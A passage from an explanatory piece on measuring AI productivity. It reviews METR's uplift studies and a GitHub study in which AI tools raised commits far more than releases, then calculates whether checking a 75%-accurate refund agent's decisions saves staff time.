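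The answers may still be too high. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

Another method doesn't require anyone to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same AI training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compared two models, it can't show how much either one helps compared with no AI, and it covered only one task with an easily measured result.

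A figure that is correct for one worker may not hold for the whole company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), some of Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. After examining internal data, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate.

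### Much more code, slightly more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) study the gap between individual gains and final results. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and combined public activity with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three.

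| What the researchers counted | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for use) | 1.3 times |

The widely reported 180% increase in coding activity is the figure for commits. Releases rose by only 30%.

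The researchers attribute the difference to bottlenecks later in the process, where people still have to review changes and prepare releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. This number describes how easily more of one can make up for too little of the other, and 0.25 means not very easily. In a simplified version of their model, with equal weight on code and human work, the formula would be:

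output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human work both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and multiplying the code by ten raises it only to 1.26. Adding more code beyond that has almost no effect unless the human work increases too. The full model has several stages like this one, and agents can help with some of the later ones.

Developers chose when to adopt the tools rather than being randomly assigned them, so somebody starting a big project might have adopted an agent and written more code just because of the project. To reduce this problem, Demirer and colleagues compared each user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, which makes the comparison more believable but can't rule out every other cause.

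A release with ten improvements counts the same as a release with one, so the 30% could understate how much the software improved. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

The researchers also looked at the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any of the four. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or good ones may need longer to find users. The data don't show which explanation is right.

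Other estimates of the effect on code are much smaller. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the US, and that this increased code contributions by 3.6%. The two studies cover different tools and measure different things, so their figures aren't directly comparable, and anyone who quotes the 180% should say what it measures.

The refund shop could have a bottleneck of its own. If its finance department sends payments only on Fridays, an agent that decides every request within a minute will hardly get customers their money any sooner. The shop would still save staff time, but it would need to change the payment schedule to make refunds much faster.

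### When checking the refund agent pays

The shop can now estimate whether an agent that is right 75% of the time saves work. Suppose staff take 10 minutes to settle a request themselves. Checking the agent's decision takes them 4 minutes, and redoing a wrong one takes another 10. If nobody checks, each mistake takes 30 minutes to put right after the customer complains. (These figures are invented.) With p as the share of decisions the agent gets right, the average staff time per request is:

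checked use = 4 + (1 − p) × 10

unchecked use = (1 − p) × 30

At 75%, checked use takes 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 6.5 minutes per request, and unchecked use takes 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 minutes. Both are faster than the 10 minutes a request takes without the agent. Over 1,000 requests, using the agent and checking every decision would save about 58 hours.

| Agent's decisions that are right | Staff alone | Agent, checked | Agent, unchecked |
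|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 min | 11 min | 21 min |
| 40% | 10 min | 10 min | 18 min |
| 60% | 10 min | 8 min | 12 min |
| 75% | 10 min | 6.5 min | 7.5 min |
| 80% | 10 min | 6 min | 6 min |
| 95% | 10 min | 4.5 min | 1.5 min |

Having a person check the agent's decisions saves time when more than 40% of them are right. That threshold is the 4 minutes needed to check a decision divided by the 10 minutes needed to make one. If checking took 8 minutes, the threshold would be 80%.

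The 75% comes from only 185 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 81%. Checked use would take 7.1 minutes at 69% and 5.9 minutes at 81%, so it is faster than staff working alone across the whole range.

The formulas count only staff time, and by that measure it is better to let the agent work unchecked above 80%. But they leave out money paid to fraudsters, and they count each customer who gives up without complaining as 30 minutes of staff time, when it is the customer who is harmed. The shop chose its 95% threshold with that kind of harm in mind, so it shouldn't lower the threshold to 80% because of this calculation.

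The agent therefore fails its specification, but it is still useful as a drafting aid. It can read each request and propose a decision for a clerk to approve or correct before any money moves.

This conclusion assumes that the clerks catch every mistake. If they miss some, each missed mistake costs 30 minutes later instead of 10 now. With m as the share of mistakes they miss, checked use becomes:

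4 + (1 − p) × (10 + 20 × m)

For this agent, the average is 6.5 + 5 × m minutes, where m is the share of mistakes the clerks miss. If they miss one in five, the average is 7.5 minutes, the same as with no checking. If they miss more than 70%, the shop would be better off without the agent. If they approve everything after a 4-minute glance, the average is 11.5 minutes.

Mistakes the clerks miss also reach customers. If the clerks miss one in five and correct the rest properly, about 50 of every 1,000 requests will end with a wrong decision, so the agent and clerks together would be right 95% of the time. But if any of those 50 is a payment outside the policy, the shop has still broken its own limit.

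The clerks may become less careful after approving a long run of correct proposals, so the shop should keep measuring how many mistakes they miss. It can occasionally insert a wrong proposal to see whether the clerk notices, with the payment software set to block it if the clerk approves it. If clerks miss many mistakes of one kind, such as wrong sums on partial refunds, they could settle those requests without the agent's proposal.

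The times need checking in practice too, because the developers in METR's first trial misjudged their own. For a few weeks, the shop's software could randomly assign each new request to a clerk working alone or a clerk with the agent's proposal. It should do this before a clerk sees the request, so that nobody can save the tedious ones for the agent. The software should record the working time, including time spent on later complaints, and the date the customer gets the money. Senior staff could then grade a sample from both groups without knowing which was which. The shop should run this trial early, because clerks who get used to the proposals may not want to work without them.
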